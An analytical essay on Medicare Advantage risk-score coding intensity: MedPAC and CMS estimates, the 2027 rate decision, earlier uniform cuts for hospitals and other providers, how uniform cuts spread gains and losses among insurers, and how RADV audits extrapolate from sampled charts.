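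The two sides disagree very little about how plans coded in 2022. The paper used a comparison like MedPAC's but rescored the 2022 diagnoses with V28, which was not yet a payment model. Many of the codes that had raised scores no longer counted, and the gap before the cut fell by about half. As KFF explains, the paper compared its result with the same 10 percent that remained under the old model. MedPAC's 10 percent describes what Medicare paid in 2022, while the paper's figure describes what it would have paid had V28 been in force.

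That leaves a smaller difference, between about 2 percent for 2022 and the 4 percent that MedPAC projects for 2026, both under V28. Most of that difference is growth between those years. The January paper assumed that insurers and doctors would report the same diagnoses under the new model as under the old one. MedPAC measured a gap of about 9 percent under V28 in 2024, using codes reported after the change, and adds 0.7 points for each year after that.

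| Year and risk model | Gap before the cut | Gap after the 5.9 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, old model, as paid | 17 percent | 10 percent |
| 2022, V28 applied backwards | about 8 percent | 1.5 to 2.0 percent |
| 2024, V28 as if fully in force | about 9 percent | about 2.5 percent |
| 2026, V28, projected | about 10 percent | about 4 percent |

(The 8 percent in the second row and the 2.5 percent in the third are calculations from the other published figures.)

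From the second row down, the estimates form a plausible series. The later rows are the relevant ones for setting the 2027 cut, since a cut has to offset coding in the year it applies to. Even those estimates may be too low. Adler and colleagues think the January estimate probably overstates how much V28 achieves, because insurers can shift their effort to conditions that still raise their payments. MedPAC concedes that its own projection doesn't explicitly allow for this either. It also found that coding grew faster between 2014 and 2015, while CMS was phasing in an earlier model that had dropped some heavily coded diagnoses.

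### Is traditional Medicare the right yardstick?

Both estimates compare Medicare Advantage with traditional Medicare, and insurers reject that comparison. The Better Medicare Alliance's *MedPAC Analysis Highlights Progress, Still Needs to Account for Differences* (2026), a statement from a coalition that promotes Medicare Advantage, argues that MedPAC misses fundamental differences between the programs. The objection raises a real question, because private plans use networks, referrals and prior authorization to manage care. *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data* reports that policymakers have questioned whether a model built on traditional Medicare claims suits these conditions. Traditional Medicare also now covers a minority of the people who could choose either program.

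The objection can mean that plan enrollees are sicker than their age, sex and Medicaid status suggest, in which case MedPAC would be counting real illness as coding. There is some evidence on this, and it mostly favors MedPAC. A 2025 study by Oseran and colleagues, which MedPAC describes, used laboratory data and medical records to measure how common several conditions were. After controlling for age and sex, it found that diabetes was more common in private plans, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. Yet in the data that determine payment, plans report obesity 96 percent more often than traditional Medicare does, and moderate kidney disease 56 percent more often. Adding further characteristics to MedPAC's comparison also barely changed its results.

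Estimates that do not rely only on demographic matching are higher still. Jacobs and Layton followed people who switched into private plans and estimated the gap at 18.6 percent for 2021, compared with MedPAC's 13 percent.

The private plans' longer diagnosis lists may be the accurate ones, which is another way to read the objection. Medicare still overpays the plans, because it estimates its prices from traditional Medicare's shorter lists.

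AHIP, the insurers' trade association, argues in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) that CMS studies coding every year and could have chosen a larger cut for 2026, so its choice of 5.9 percent, the legal minimum, shows that MedPAC's figure of 16 percent was wrong. MedPAC has since lowered that figure, so AHIP was right that it was too high, but the inference is weak. CMS also chose the minimum for 2022, a year in which the January paper, co-written by the head of Medicare, accepts that about 10 percent went uncorrected. CMS's choice of the minimum seems to reflect what it is willing to do more than what it has measured.

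Defenses of MedPAC, such as the USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026), point out that MedPAC publishes its full method. CMS does not publish comparable detail on the analysis behind its choice of a 5.9 percent cut.

### The decision for 2027

In January 2026, CMS proposed rates that would have left average payments to private plans almost unchanged. In April it finalized a 2.48 percent increase, which it estimates is worth over $13 billion. CMS's fact sheet, *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), breaks down both the proposed and final rates.

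| Expected change in average payment, 2026 to 2027 (percent) | Proposed | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in costs | 4.97 | 5.33 |
| Regional repricing | not yet known | −0.17 |
| Quality ratings | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Coding adjustment | 0 | 0 |
| Risk model and normalization | −3.32 | −1.12 |
| Sources of diagnoses | −1.53 | −1.53 |
| Total | 0.09 | 2.48 |

The zeros for the coding adjustment mean it stayed at 5.9 percent. The row for sources of diagnoses reflects a decision to stop counting most diagnoses that insurers add from chart reviews without tying them to a visit.

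Almost all of the difference is in the risk model row. CMS dropped the recalibration and kept V28 with its 2018 and 2019 data. The remaining −1.12 comes entirely from the normalization factor, which rises from 1.067 in 2026 to 1.079 in 2027. With the five-year trend line that CMS first proposed, the row would have been about −1.5. So dropping the recalibration gained insurers roughly 1.8 points, and the shorter trend line gained them nearly 0.4.

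Recalibration would have lowered payments even though CMS scales every model to an average of 1.0 in traditional Medicare. This can happen if private plan enrollees have more of the conditions whose factors fall, because their scores then drop relative to those of people in traditional Medicare. CMS's own analysis is consistent with this explanation. CMS attributes the changes in the factors mainly to increased coding in traditional Medicare between 2019 and 2024, and the factors fell for several conditions that are common in private plans, such as lung disease, kidney disease and depression.

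CMS dropped the recalibration and kept the old model to give the market more time to adjust to V28, whose phase-in had only just ended. In Section I of its responses to comments, it still calls the proposed model methodologically sound. It also warns that a model becomes less accurate as it ages, and that the longer CMS waits, the harder the eventual change will be on insurers.

Insurers had also complained about the model's treatment of skin substitutes, which are costly wound coverings. Traditional Medicare's spending on them rose from about $1 billion in 2021 to over $10 billion in 2024, and a 90 percent price cut followed in 2026. Commenters said that a model built on 2024 spending would overprice skin conditions and underprice everything else. In its letter to CMS, MedPAC (2026) strongly supported using the new data but thought the concern plausible enough to suggest rerunning the model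 with current prices. When CMS did so, the factor for skin conditions rose 9.5 percent instead of 42.9 percent, but raw scores in private plans were 0.1 percent lower on average than in the proposed model, so the change would have left insurers as a group slightly worse off.

CMS gives much less reasoning for the coding adjustment, in Section L. It says its analysis found the minimum, applied uniformly, sufficient for 2027, but it doesn't estimate the gap. Some commenters wanted a larger cut, or one that varied with how heavily each insurer codes. Others feared that a larger cut would overcorrect now that V28 was in place. CMS told both groups it would keep monitoring.

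A calculation by the economist Matthew Fiedler suggests that the minimum is too low. Fiedler's *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* (2026) uses CMS's projections to estimate that the proposed policies together would narrow the gap between private plans and traditional Medicare by 2.4 points in 2027. MedPAC expects about 4 points to remain in 2026, and the gap tends to grow, so even the full proposal would have left an excess. The fact sheet's figures give almost the same result, since 2.5 points of growth in plan scores minus 3.32 and 1.53 is about −2.4. With the final figures instead of the proposed ones, the result is about −0.15, so by that arithmetic the excess in 2027 will be nearly what it was in 2026.

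### The hospital cuts after 2008

Hospitals went through the most complete uniform cut, which took about sixteen years. In October 2007, the start of fiscal 2008, CMS replaced its 538 DRGs with 745 new ones that separated stays by severity much more finely. Complications that had not affected payment now did, and CMS expected hospitals to start recording them. Its actuaries, drawing partly on Maryland's experience when its hospitals moved to a finer system, forecast that better documentation and coding would raise payments by 4.8 percent with no change in patients. CMS planned to offset this increase in advance, with cuts of 1.2 percent in 2008 and 1.8 percent in each of the next two years.

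Hospitals protested that CMS was punishing them for something they had not yet done. Within weeks Congress reduced the cuts to 0.6 percent for 2008 and 0.9 percent for 2009. In exchange, it told CMS to measure afterwards what had happened, correct the rates and recover any overpayment from those two years.

CMS measured the effect of documentation and coding by running claims from 2008 through both the new Grouper, the program that assigns stays to DRGs, and the old one. Sicker patients should raise the average weight under either version, while complications that hospitals recorded only because the new system paid for them would raise it mainly under the new one. CMS also ran claims from before the change through both programs to remove differences caused by the software itself. It concluded that documentation and coding had raised payments by 2.5 percent in 2008 and by a cumulative 5.4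 percent by 2009. Hospitals replied that some of this was real growth in severity, but the forecast of 4.8 percent had been, if anything, a little low.

Rates needed to fall by 5.4 percent and CMS had already taken 1.5 percent, so they were still 3.9 percent too high. CMS also had two years of overpayments to recover, 1.9 percent for 2008 and 3.9 percent for 2009. It began with the overpayments, holding rates 2.9 percent lower in 2011 and again in 2012, and made the permanent correction in 2012 and 2013.

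Because of the delay, hospitals received uncorrected rates in 2010, 2011 and 2012, and the original law did not let CMS recover money for those years. In January 2013, Congress ordered CMS to collect $11 billion between 2014 and 2017. CMS did so through small, cumulative cuts, but the last one had to be nearly twice the planned size to reach the total.

| Fiscal year | Permanent cut added (percent) | Temporary cut in force (percent) |
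|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2009 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2010 | 0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 2012 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 2013 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 2014 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2015 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 2016 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2017 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 2023 | 0 | about 0.9 |

The permanent cuts add up to the measured 5.4 percent. The temporary cuts were supposed to end once CMS had recovered its money, but Congress chose to reverse them gradually, by about half a percentage point a year from 2018 to 2023. That restored just under 3 of the 3.9 points, and hospitals have complained about the remaining 0.9 ever since.

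The estimate held up quite well, so the problem was the timing of the cut. Hospitals that had coded cautiously in 2008 took the same percentage cut in 2017 as those that had not, and a hospital that opened in between helped repay money it had never received. The measurement also depended on a sudden change of rules. Running the same claims through two Groupers isolates the coding response to new payment rules, but not a gradual rise under existing rules, which is what AI tools are likely to produce. To measure that, CMS would need patient charts or a comparison group, as in Medicare Advantage.

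### Nursing facilities and home health agencies

CMS has since used the same method, with variations, when it changed how it pays two other kinds of provider. In October 2019 it stopped paying skilled nursing facilities mainly by the minutes of therapy they gave and began paying by patients' recorded characteristics. Facilities cut therapy by roughly 30 percent and reported more depression and swallowing problems, both of which now raised payment. Spending rose by about 5 percent, although CMS had intended it to stay the same.

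The pandemic arrived five months into the new system, so CMS had to separate the pandemic's effects from those of the payment change. It excluded patients with COVID-19 and those admitted under emergency waivers, and calculated an excess of 4.6 percent. It first proposed to remove the full excess in one year, then split the cut into 2.3 percent in fiscal 2023 and 2.3 percent in fiscal 2024. The cut has been fully in place since October 2023. CMS did not try to recover its overpayments from the first three years. It had acted faster a decade earlier, when spending jumped after a previous change of system and it lowered nursing facility payments by a net 11.1 percent in a single year.

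Home health agencies moved to a new payment system in January 2020 that no longer paid more for additional therapy visits. CMS lowered the base rate by 4.36 percent in advance to offset the changes in behavior it expected. The law requires CMS to compare expected with actual behavior for each year through 2026, correct the rate permanently, and recover past differences through temporary cuts.

In each year from 2023 to 2025, CMS found that a further permanent cut was due but applied only half of it to limit the immediate effect on agencies. The cuts it applied were 3.9, 2.9 and 2.0 percent. Because the rate stayed too high, overpayments kept accumulating, and CMS estimated that they totaled about $4.5 billion for 2020 through 2023. For 2026, CMS proposed a permanent cut of about 4.1 percent, plus a temporary cut of 5 percent to begin recovering the overpayments. After agencies protested,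 it settled on 1.0 and 3 percent, and total payments fell by an estimated 1.3 percent instead of 6.4 percent. At that pace, the recovery will take years.

Agencies dispute the measurement behind the cuts as well as their size. To estimate what the old system would have paid, CMS reprices recent care under the old rules, which paid more when patients received more therapy. Agencies now provide less therapy, which lowers the estimate and makes the excess in current payments look larger. Part of what CMS recovers as a response to the new prices therefore comes from a change in care, not in coding. A payer may reasonably want that money back too, since it is buying fewer visits, but the percentage cut is a poor estimate of how much agencies inflated their reports.

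Congress and CMS have been more lenient with private insurers than with any of these providers. Congress required CMS to measure the hospitals' excess and recover the overpayments, and it imposed similar duties for home health. For Medicare Advantage, Congress set a minimum percentage cut, which has not changed since 2018, and CMS has never used a uniform cut to recover an earlier year's excess. MedPAC estimates the total excess for 2007 through 2026 at $233 billion.

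## Who gains and loses under a uniform cut

If CMS measured the average excess in coding perfectly and cut every score by that amount, total spending would be correct, but CMS could still pay every insurer the wrong amount.

### Two insurers, one percentage

Suppose two insurers are the same size and have equally healthy members. Insurer A reports enough extra diagnoses to make its scores 20 percent too high, while insurer B reports what doctors in traditional Medicare would. The average score is 1.10 times what it should be, so CMS divides every score by 1.10, a cut of about 9.1 percent. A now receives 1.20 / 1.10, or 1.091 times the correct amount, and B receives 1 / 1.10, or 0.909 times the correct amount. Total payments are correct, but B is underpaid by as much as A is overpaid.

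The next year B hires A's coding vendor. Both insurers' scores are now 20 percent too high, so CMS divides by 1.20 and each insurer receives the correct amount.

| Payment as a multiple of the correct amount | B reports normally | B over-codes by 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports normally | A 1.00, B 1.00 | A 0.909, B 1.091 |
| A over-codes by 20 percent | A 1.091, B 0.909 | A 1.00, B 1.00 |

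A and B face a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by over-coding whatever the other does. If both over-code, each ends up with the payment it started with, less what it spends on coding. The incentive to over-code grows with the number of insurers. An insurer with 1 percent of all members that inflates its scores by 20 percent raises the average by only 0.2 percent, so the next cut takes back about a hundredth of its gain.

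When both insurers over-code, their totals are right again, but CMS learns much less from the codes. Suppose an insurer has 90 members who cost $10,000 each and ten who cost $14,000 each because they have a certain condition. The insurer reports the condition for those ten and for ten others who don't have it. Its payments should total $1,040,000 but come to $1,080,000, so CMS cuts every payment by 3.7 percent. The insurer now receives $13,481 for each of the twenty members it reported, though the ten with the condition cost $14,000 each and the other ten cost $10,000. It receives $9,630 for each of the remaining eighty. The insurer loses the most per member on those who have the condition, even though Medicare adjusts payments for health so that insurers won't avoid sick people.

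### How far apart insurers are

Real insurers differ even more than A and B. MedPAC estimated coding intensity in 2024 for each parent organization with at least 25,000 enrollees. For about half of these organizations, which had only 16 percent of enrollees, the 5.9 percent cut took away more than their coding had added. The other half, with 84 percent of enrollees, kept part of what their coding had added. Coding intensity at the ten largest organizations ranged from about 8 percent below traditional Medicare to about 20 percent above it, and eight of the ten were at least 5 points above the level that the cut offsets.

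The table shows how insurers across the range of the ten largest would fare under the 5.9 percent cut and under the 9.3 percent cut that would remove the whole average excess in 2026.

| Insurer's coding relative to traditional Medicare | Payment after a 5.9 percent cut | Payment after a 9.3 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| 8 percent below | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| The same | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 10 percent above | 1.04 | 1.00 |
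| 20 percent above | 1.13 | 1.09 |

Payments are multiples of what the insurer would receive if it coded as traditional Medicare does and CMS made no cut. The larger cut corrects total payments, but an insurer that codes like traditional Medicare then loses 9 percent instead of 6, and the heaviest coder still gains 9 percent.

UnitedHealth received a disproportionate share of the gains from intensive coding. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (Kronick, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compared 697 contracts from 193 insurers with traditional Medicare. In 2021 the average risk score was 1.26 in private plans and 1.07 for a comparable group in traditional Medicare. UnitedHealth's average was 0.28 higher than it would have been under traditional Medicare's coding patterns, while Kaiser Permanente coded only slightly more intensely than traditional Medicare.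 The paper estimated that insurers received $33 billion in extra revenue, of which $13.9 billion, or 42 percent, went to UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth had 27 percent of the members, according to HealthDay, so it gained about twice as much per member as the rest of the industry.

UnitedHealth denies that Medicare overpays it and disputes MedPAC's estimates, according to the Star Tribune's *Why UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage program is under attack*. Insurers generally say that higher scores reflect sicker members. This explanation is more plausible for a single insurer than for the whole program, because one insurer may attract sicker people, and Kronick and colleagues acknowledge that differences in health may have affected their estimates. It is most plausible for raw comparisons. Healthcare Dive cites an analysis by ACHP, a group of nonprofit insurers, which found that average scores in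 2023 were 36.2 percent higher at UnitedHealthcare and 19.2 percent higher at Humana than at ACHP's member insurers. Differences in health could easily explain some of that gap.

*Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (Chang, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) deals with this problem better by looking only at people who had just left traditional Medicare, where insurers had no hand in their diagnoses. It compared private contracts within the same local market and adjusted for each person's risk score from the year before. In Los Angeles County, the share of these new members coded with complicated diabetes still ranged from 13 to 18 percent, depending on the contract. Across the country, the contracts that coded most intensely were also less likely to provide treatments that matched the diagnoses, which is hard to explain if their members were sicker. The samples were small, with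 a median of 49 people per contract, and the researchers say their ranking doesn't prove improper reporting. But the results make illness an unlikely explanation for most of the spread.

### The same saving, distributed differently

The change to the V28 risk model lowered payments by nearly the same average percentage as the uniform cut. Marr, Ryan and Meyers (2026), in *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*, scored 2021 diagnoses under both the old model and V28. Scores were 5.8 percent lower on average under V28. They fell by 17.9 percent at the insurer SCAN and about 8 percent at UnitedHealthcare, but hardly at all at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan. Insurers outside the ten largest lost 2.8 percent, about half of what a uniform cut of the same average size would have cost them.

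Contracts that coded more intensely generally lost more, so V28 took most of its savings from the insurers that had caused most of the excess. But an insurer's losses depended on which conditions it had reported, which is only a rough guide to how much it had over-reported. MedPAC found three organizations that had all coded between 14.5 and 14.9 percent above traditional Medicare under the old model, but were 0.5, 8.6 and 11.8 percent above it under V28. Kaiser was among the insurers that lost the most in Marr and colleagues' comparison, although Kronick and colleagues had found its coding close to traditional Medicare's.

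### Hospitals

The evidence on differences between hospitals is thinner, but Wennberg and colleagues' figures for commercial patients allow a rough calculation. The share of complex stays rose 13 percentage points at the fastest-growing tenth of hospitals and about 4 points at the rest. If all the hospitals are the same size and a complex stay pays 28 percent more than an ordinary one, as a pneumonia stay with one ordinary complication does, the change in coding would have raised the average payment by 3.2 percent at the fast growers, 1.0 percent at the others, and about 1.2 percent overall.

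A uniform cut of 1.2 percent would leave the fast growers about 2 percent better off than before the rise and the other hospitals 0.2 percent worse off. A hospital whose mix of stays had not changed would lose the full 1.2 percent. When a small group causes much of the rise, a uniform cut costs the other hospitals fairly little but lets that group keep most of its gain.

### What enrollees lose

Insurers can pass a cut on to their members, and how much they pass on depends on how Medicare sets the payment. Each insurer submits a bid, its estimate of the cost of covering its members. Medicare compares the bid with a benchmark, which is the most it will pay in that county multiplied by the insurer's average risk score. If the bid is lower, as it almost always is, the insurer receives a share of the difference as a rebate, which it uses mostly for extra benefits and lower costs for members.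 A higher risk score raises the benchmark and therefore the rebate.

MedPAC illustrates this with three plans that cover identical people at a cost of $900 a month. Plans A and B have 3.5 quality stars and a county benchmark of $952. Plan Z has five stars, which raise its benchmark to $1,000 and its share of the difference between benchmark and bid from 65 to 70 percent. The only other difference among the plans is that B codes more heavily. The last column adds a calculation of what would happen if CMS raised its cut from 5.9 to 9.3 percent and the bids stayed the same.

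| Plan | Risk score | Monthly rebate | Rebate after the larger cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, average quality | 0.97 | $15 | none |
| B, average quality, heavy coding | 1.03 | $52 | $29 |
| Z, top quality | 0.97 | $49 | $24 |

Heavy coding is worth slightly more to B than a top quality rating is to Z. The larger cut reduces every score by the same percentage, but it eliminates A's rebate and leaves A's benchmark about $10 below its costs, while B can still offer extra benefits. In Fortune's *Medicare Advantage’s diagnosing tactics made insurers like UnitedHealthGroup $33 billion richer* (2025), Kronick argues that an insurer's success in the program depends largely on how aggressively it codes. A larger uniform cut would make success depend even more on coding.

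Bids don't stay the same, however, and insurers have absorbed cuts better than they predict. KFF describes an analysis that found insurers passed on only 17 to 24 percent of the expected payment reduction to members, through lower benefits or higher costs, in the first two years of V28. Earlier research had found that they passed on about half. Some of the expected reduction probably never happened, because the estimate assumed that insurers would not change their coding. MedPAC found that the average rebate reached a record $222 per member per month in 2026, with V28 fully in force, because insurers had lowered their bids.

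The longer record is similar. In 2010, when the first uniform cut took effect, private plans covered 26 percent of eligible people, or 11.3 million. By 2025 they covered 55 percent, or 34.9 million, according to MedPAC. These numbers show that the program as a whole could withstand the cut, but they don't show what low-coding insurers lost.

Fortune's *UnitedHealthcare and Humana are ending Medicare Advantage plans for nearly 1 million* (2026) describes how the two largest insurers are dropping plans for 2027. An actuarial consultant explains in the article that insurers end a plan either to lose its members or to move them to a leaner, more profitable one. *Insurers say their 2027 Medicare Advantage offerings preserve benefits* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that the largest insurers are also cutting dental allowances and premium discounts.

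The coding adjustment can't explain the timing of the changes, because it has been 5.9 percent since 2018 and CMS is raising average payments for 2027. Parduhn (2026), in *Here's how much insurers are cutting Medicare Advantage plans for 2027*, attributes the changes to insurers trying to restore their margins after years of unexpectedly high medical spending. The total number of plans is nearly flat, at 5,532 compared with 5,553 in 2026. If the estimates of their coding are roughly right, UnitedHealthcare and Humana should also be among the last insurers that a uniform cut drives out.

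### Insurers that code little

The case that small and safety-net insurers lose is stronger. ACAP, a trade group of safety-net health plans, reports in *Coding Intensity Options* that average risk scores fell by 3 percent between 2017 and 2021 in its members' plans for people who qualify for both Medicare and Medicaid. MedPAC estimated at the time that scores across Medicare Advantage rose by about 6 points relative to traditional Medicare over the same years. ACAP says scores fell in its members' plans because many enrollees use community clinics, which are set up to treat patients and not to document every diagnosis. If a clinic doesn't record a condition, the insurer receives nothing for it, and CMS then takes 5.9 percent off the rest.

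ACAP has a stake in the outcome, and its comparison isn't exact, because an average score can also fall when healthier members join. But its account fits MedPAC's finding that half of all organizations lose from the cut. ACAP also says its members need chart reviews to make up for thin clinic records, so a rule against chart reviews would hurt them too. In Bloomberg Law's *Medicare Proposal Seeks to Limit Insurer Tactic, Extra Payments* (2026), the economist David Meyers says most smaller insurers hardly use chart reviews and would probably gain from CMS's narrower rule for 2027, which excludes only diagnoses not tied to a visit. ACAP's members may be exceptions.

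No one knows whether the cut has driven any of them out. Bloomberg Law's *Niche Medicare Plans for Poor, Unhealthy at Risk Under New Rule* (2024) describes small nonprofit plans that expected their 2025 payments to fall short of their costs, but that prediction concerned payment rates as a whole. Emerson's *7 health system-owned insurers exiting Medicare Advantage in 2027* (2026) lists seven insurers that are leaving the program, including Christus and Providence, all owned by hospital systems. Medical costs, V28 and the coding adjustment could all have contributed, and nobody has yet separated their effects.

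### The case for treating everyone alike

A uniform cut lets CMS reduce payments without accusing any insurer of wrongdoing. This is an advantage when much of the rise comes from fuller recording, because an insurer that reports only real, documented conditions has broken no rule. But the cut also reduces payments to insurers that code like traditional Medicare and did nothing to cause the excess.

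A stronger argument for a uniform cut is that it preserves the differences between insurers, some of which are real. MedPAC's method assumes that demographically similar people are equally ill. Errors in that assumption partly cancel across 35 million people, but they may not cancel for one insurer with unusually sick members. Marr and colleagues concede that the same measure may pick up real illness when applied to a single contract. Setting a separate cut for each insurer, as some proposals would, might therefore penalize an insurer for enrolling sick people. This is a reason for some caution about insurer-specific estimates, but not for ignoring a 28-point spread among the ten largest insurers.

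CMS also needs no medical records for a uniform cut, which saves both sides much work. But it needs an estimate of how patients would have been coded otherwise, and that estimate can be wrong or open to bargaining. CMS first proposed a 3.74 percent cut for 2010, according to MedPAC, then settled on 3.41 percent after changing its method in response to stakeholders' concerns (CMS 2009). GAO, Congress's audit agency, later estimated that private-plan scores in 2010 had been 4.8 to 7.1 percent too high.

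The cut applies to every insurer, and defenders also call it hard to evade, but an insurer can offset it by adding codes, since each new code still earns 94 percent of its price. MedPAC estimated that the excess left after the cut grew from 2 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2023. Over that period, coding intensity rose from 8 to 17 percent, while the cut rose by only about half a percentage point.

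The best argument for the uniform cut is that it saves a lot of money immediately. MedPAC values the 4 points of excess that remain in 2026 at $22 billion, so removing another 6 or 7 points would save roughly $35 billion to $40 billion a year. The savings start with the first monthly payment, and CMS doesn't have to review charts or hear appeals to get them.

However, the saving depends on how large a cut CMS is willing to make, and a single percentage gives every insurer the same reason to lobby. The rate proposal for 2027 drew nearly 47,000 comments, a record, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*. Patil and Schmidt, writing for Georgetown University, note that CMS often revises its proposals upward and that the final increase for 2027 is 4.98 percent, or about $26 billion, including expected growth in risk scores. Some of that growth will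 come from changes in the population, and the rest from coding that the fixed cut won't offset.

### The cycle of coding and cutting

If the two-insurer example holds, low coders will copy high coders until everyone codes heavily and takes a large cut. This has only partly happened in Medicare Advantage. Coding intensity rose in most years before V28, and MedPAC describes one way it spreads. A 2025 study by Meyers and colleagues followed primary care doctors who joined corporate practices. The risk scores of their private-plan patients were 25 percent higher after two years and 35 percent higher after five, but the patients used no more care and their prescription-based risk scores did not rise.

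After more than a decade of uniform cuts, though, the largest insurers still differ by 28 points. Low coders have probably lagged because coding used to be expensive. An insurer had to buy practices, send nurses to members' homes or pay people to read charts. Software that finds the same diagnoses for much less money removes most of that obstacle, so low coders may close the gap by copying high coders, which would raise spending until CMS raises the cut. No study has yet measured this predicted effect.

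The hospital cuts after 2008 also reduced payments to hospitals that had not changed their coding. A hospital that still coded in 2013 as it had in 2007 received 5.4 percent less than it would have without the permanent cuts, so hospitals needed the new coding habits to break even. If AI tools raise the average coding level again and CMS responds the same way, hospitals that adopt the tools late will take the cut without having had the earlier gain, and those that refuse them will lose that money every year.

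## How a case-level audit works

An audit checks reported diagnoses against medical records, so it needs no estimate of how patients would have scored under other coding habits. The main audit program in Medicare Advantage is Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV), which Shumate and colleagues describe as CMS's principal way of enforcing its documentation rule. The health department's inspector general runs separate audits. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* that two of them recently found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years at a Humana plan and a UnitedHealthcare plan.

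Insurers and CMS have disputed since 2010 how far CMS may generalize from the charts it reads, and whether it owes insurers an allowance for errors in its own price data.

### From contract to repayment

CMS audits individual contracts rather than whole companies. A contract is an agreement between CMS and an insurer, and it can cover several plans. Diagnoses from one year set payments for the next, so an audit of payment year 2018 examines records of care given in 2017.

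CMS has usually audited only a few contracts and has tried to pick those where it expects the most errors. When it issued its audit rule in 2023, it said it would keep concentrating on the insurers at highest risk of improper payment, according to Spivey's *CMS Sets Sights on MA Plans*. The nonprofit insurers in ACHP did not believe it, and their president, Ceci Connolly, complained that the rule "fails to target the most egregious diagnosis coding violations" (Managed Healthcare Executive, *Insurers Prepare to Fight RADV Rule*). In May 2025 CMS announced that it would audit every eligible contract each year, which would end the dispute over which contracts to choose.

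CMS draws a random sample of enrollees within a contract. Under the method it published in 2012, enrollees qualified only if they had spent the whole diagnosis year in the contract and at least one reported condition had raised the payment. CMS sorted them by risk score into three equal groups and drew up to 67 from each, for a maximum of 201. People with high scores have more codes that can fail, so CMS sampled each group separately to avoid distorting the result by drawing too many of them by chance. The sample has to be random for CMS to apply the result to everyone else. An auditor who picks the most suspicious cases may find more errors but can't generalize from them to the cases left out.

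The insurer then collects the records, usually from hospitals and doctors who have no direct stake in the audit. An acceptable record documents a face-to-face encounter with a hospital or clinician during the diagnosis year, and a visit note needs the clinician's signature and credentials. If the insurer can't produce an acceptable record, the diagnosis fails, even if the patient has the condition. But the insurer chooses which records to send, and only one acceptable record has to support the diagnosis. This is an easier test to pass than requiring the patient's records as a whole to support it.

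In a RADV audit, certified coders check whether the records an insurer sends support any diagnosis in the same payment category as the one it submitted. A slightly wrong code therefore costs the insurer nothing if the right one would have paid the same. Coders apply the official coding rules and don't second-guess the doctor's medical judgment, so RADV will usually miss a false diagnosis that a doctor signed, though it will catch one that nobody documented. A clinical review, like the obstetrician's review of anemia codes for the Blue Cross plan, can reject codes that the coders would accept.

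For each sampled person, CMS removes the conditions that the medical records don't support, recalculates the risk score and compares the original payment with the corrected one. If the records of the 80-year-old man in the government's example didn't support his diabetes code, the overpayment would be the $105 a month that the code added, before normalization and the coding adjustment. Those two adjustments reduce both payments, so the insurer returns only what it was paid for the code.

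An insurer can appeal the coders' decisions or CMS's calculation. An appeal starts with a reconsideration, then goes to a hearing officer and finally to the head of CMS, who may decline to review it. CMS proposed changes to the process in November 2023, and insurers must now finish disputing the coders' decisions before they can dispute the calculation. Insurers can't use this process to challenge the audit method, so that dispute has gone to court. All of this takes years, and Proskauer's *Medicare Advantage Under Continued Scrutiny*, a law firm's review, describes CMS as still working through a backlog of RADV audits.

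### From 200 charts to 50,000 members

For many years an insurer had to repay only the overpayments CMS found in the sample. Shumate and colleagues concede that this brought in little money from the few plans audited. In December 2010, CMS proposed drawing a statistically valid sample from each audited contract and extrapolating the results to the whole contract, according to *Overview and Implications of CMS's Proposed Changes to MA RADV* (2022) by the consultancy Avalere Health.

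Suppose a contract has 50,000 eligible enrollees and CMS samples 200 of them. The average overpayment in the sample is $500 per person, with a standard error of $100. The standard error measures how far a sample's average is likely to fall from the true average by chance. These figures would result, for example, if one enrollee in nine had an overpayment of $4,500 and the rest had none.

If the insurer repays only the errors in the 200-person sample, which average $500 per person, it owes $100,000. If CMS applies that average to all 50,000 people, the insurer owes $25 million. CMS can also allow for sampling error by using the lower end of a 90 percent confidence interval, which is $500 minus 1.645 standard errors, or $335.50 per person. The insurer then owes about $16.8 million.

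The same 200 charts can thus support a repayment demand of $100,000 or $25 million. Under the sample-only rule, the insurer keeps 99.6 percent of its overpayment even after an audit has caught it. The repayment would not deter the insurer, though a fine or a lawsuit still might.

The $25 million figure is correct on average over many audits, but about one time in six it will exceed the true overpayment by more than $5 million, and an insurer that draws such an unlucky sample has a fair complaint. If CMS bills the lower end of the interval instead, the insurer overpays only about one time in twenty, and even less often here, because a sample that happens to include too many large errors also has a larger standard error, which lowers the bill. In return, CMS expects to leave about a third of the money with the insurer.

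A larger sample reduces that loss.

| Enrollees sampled | Standard error | Repayment for the sample only | Repayment at the lower end of the 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $200 | $25,000 | $8.6 million |
| 200 | $100 | $100,000 | $16.8 million |
| 800 | $50 | $400,000 | $20.9 million |

Reading records for 600 more people raises the recovery by about $4 million, which would justify almost any plausible cost per chart. But the insurer also has to find those records, and certified coders are scarce.

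Using the lower end also means that insurers with the same total overpayment can repay different amounts, depending on how their errors are spread. Suppose half the members in another contract of the same size have an overpayment of $1,000 each. The average is again $500, but the errors vary much less, so the standard error is only about $35. That insurer would repay $22.1 million, compared with $16.8 million for the insurer with a few large errors.

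CMS's 2012 method was even more generous, using the lower end of a 99 percent confidence interval. In the main example this gives about $12.1 million, less than half the estimated overpayment. The 2023 rule did not set a sample size or an interval, and it let CMS use any statistically valid method that suits the audit, so insurers could not work out from the rule how much an audit might cost them.

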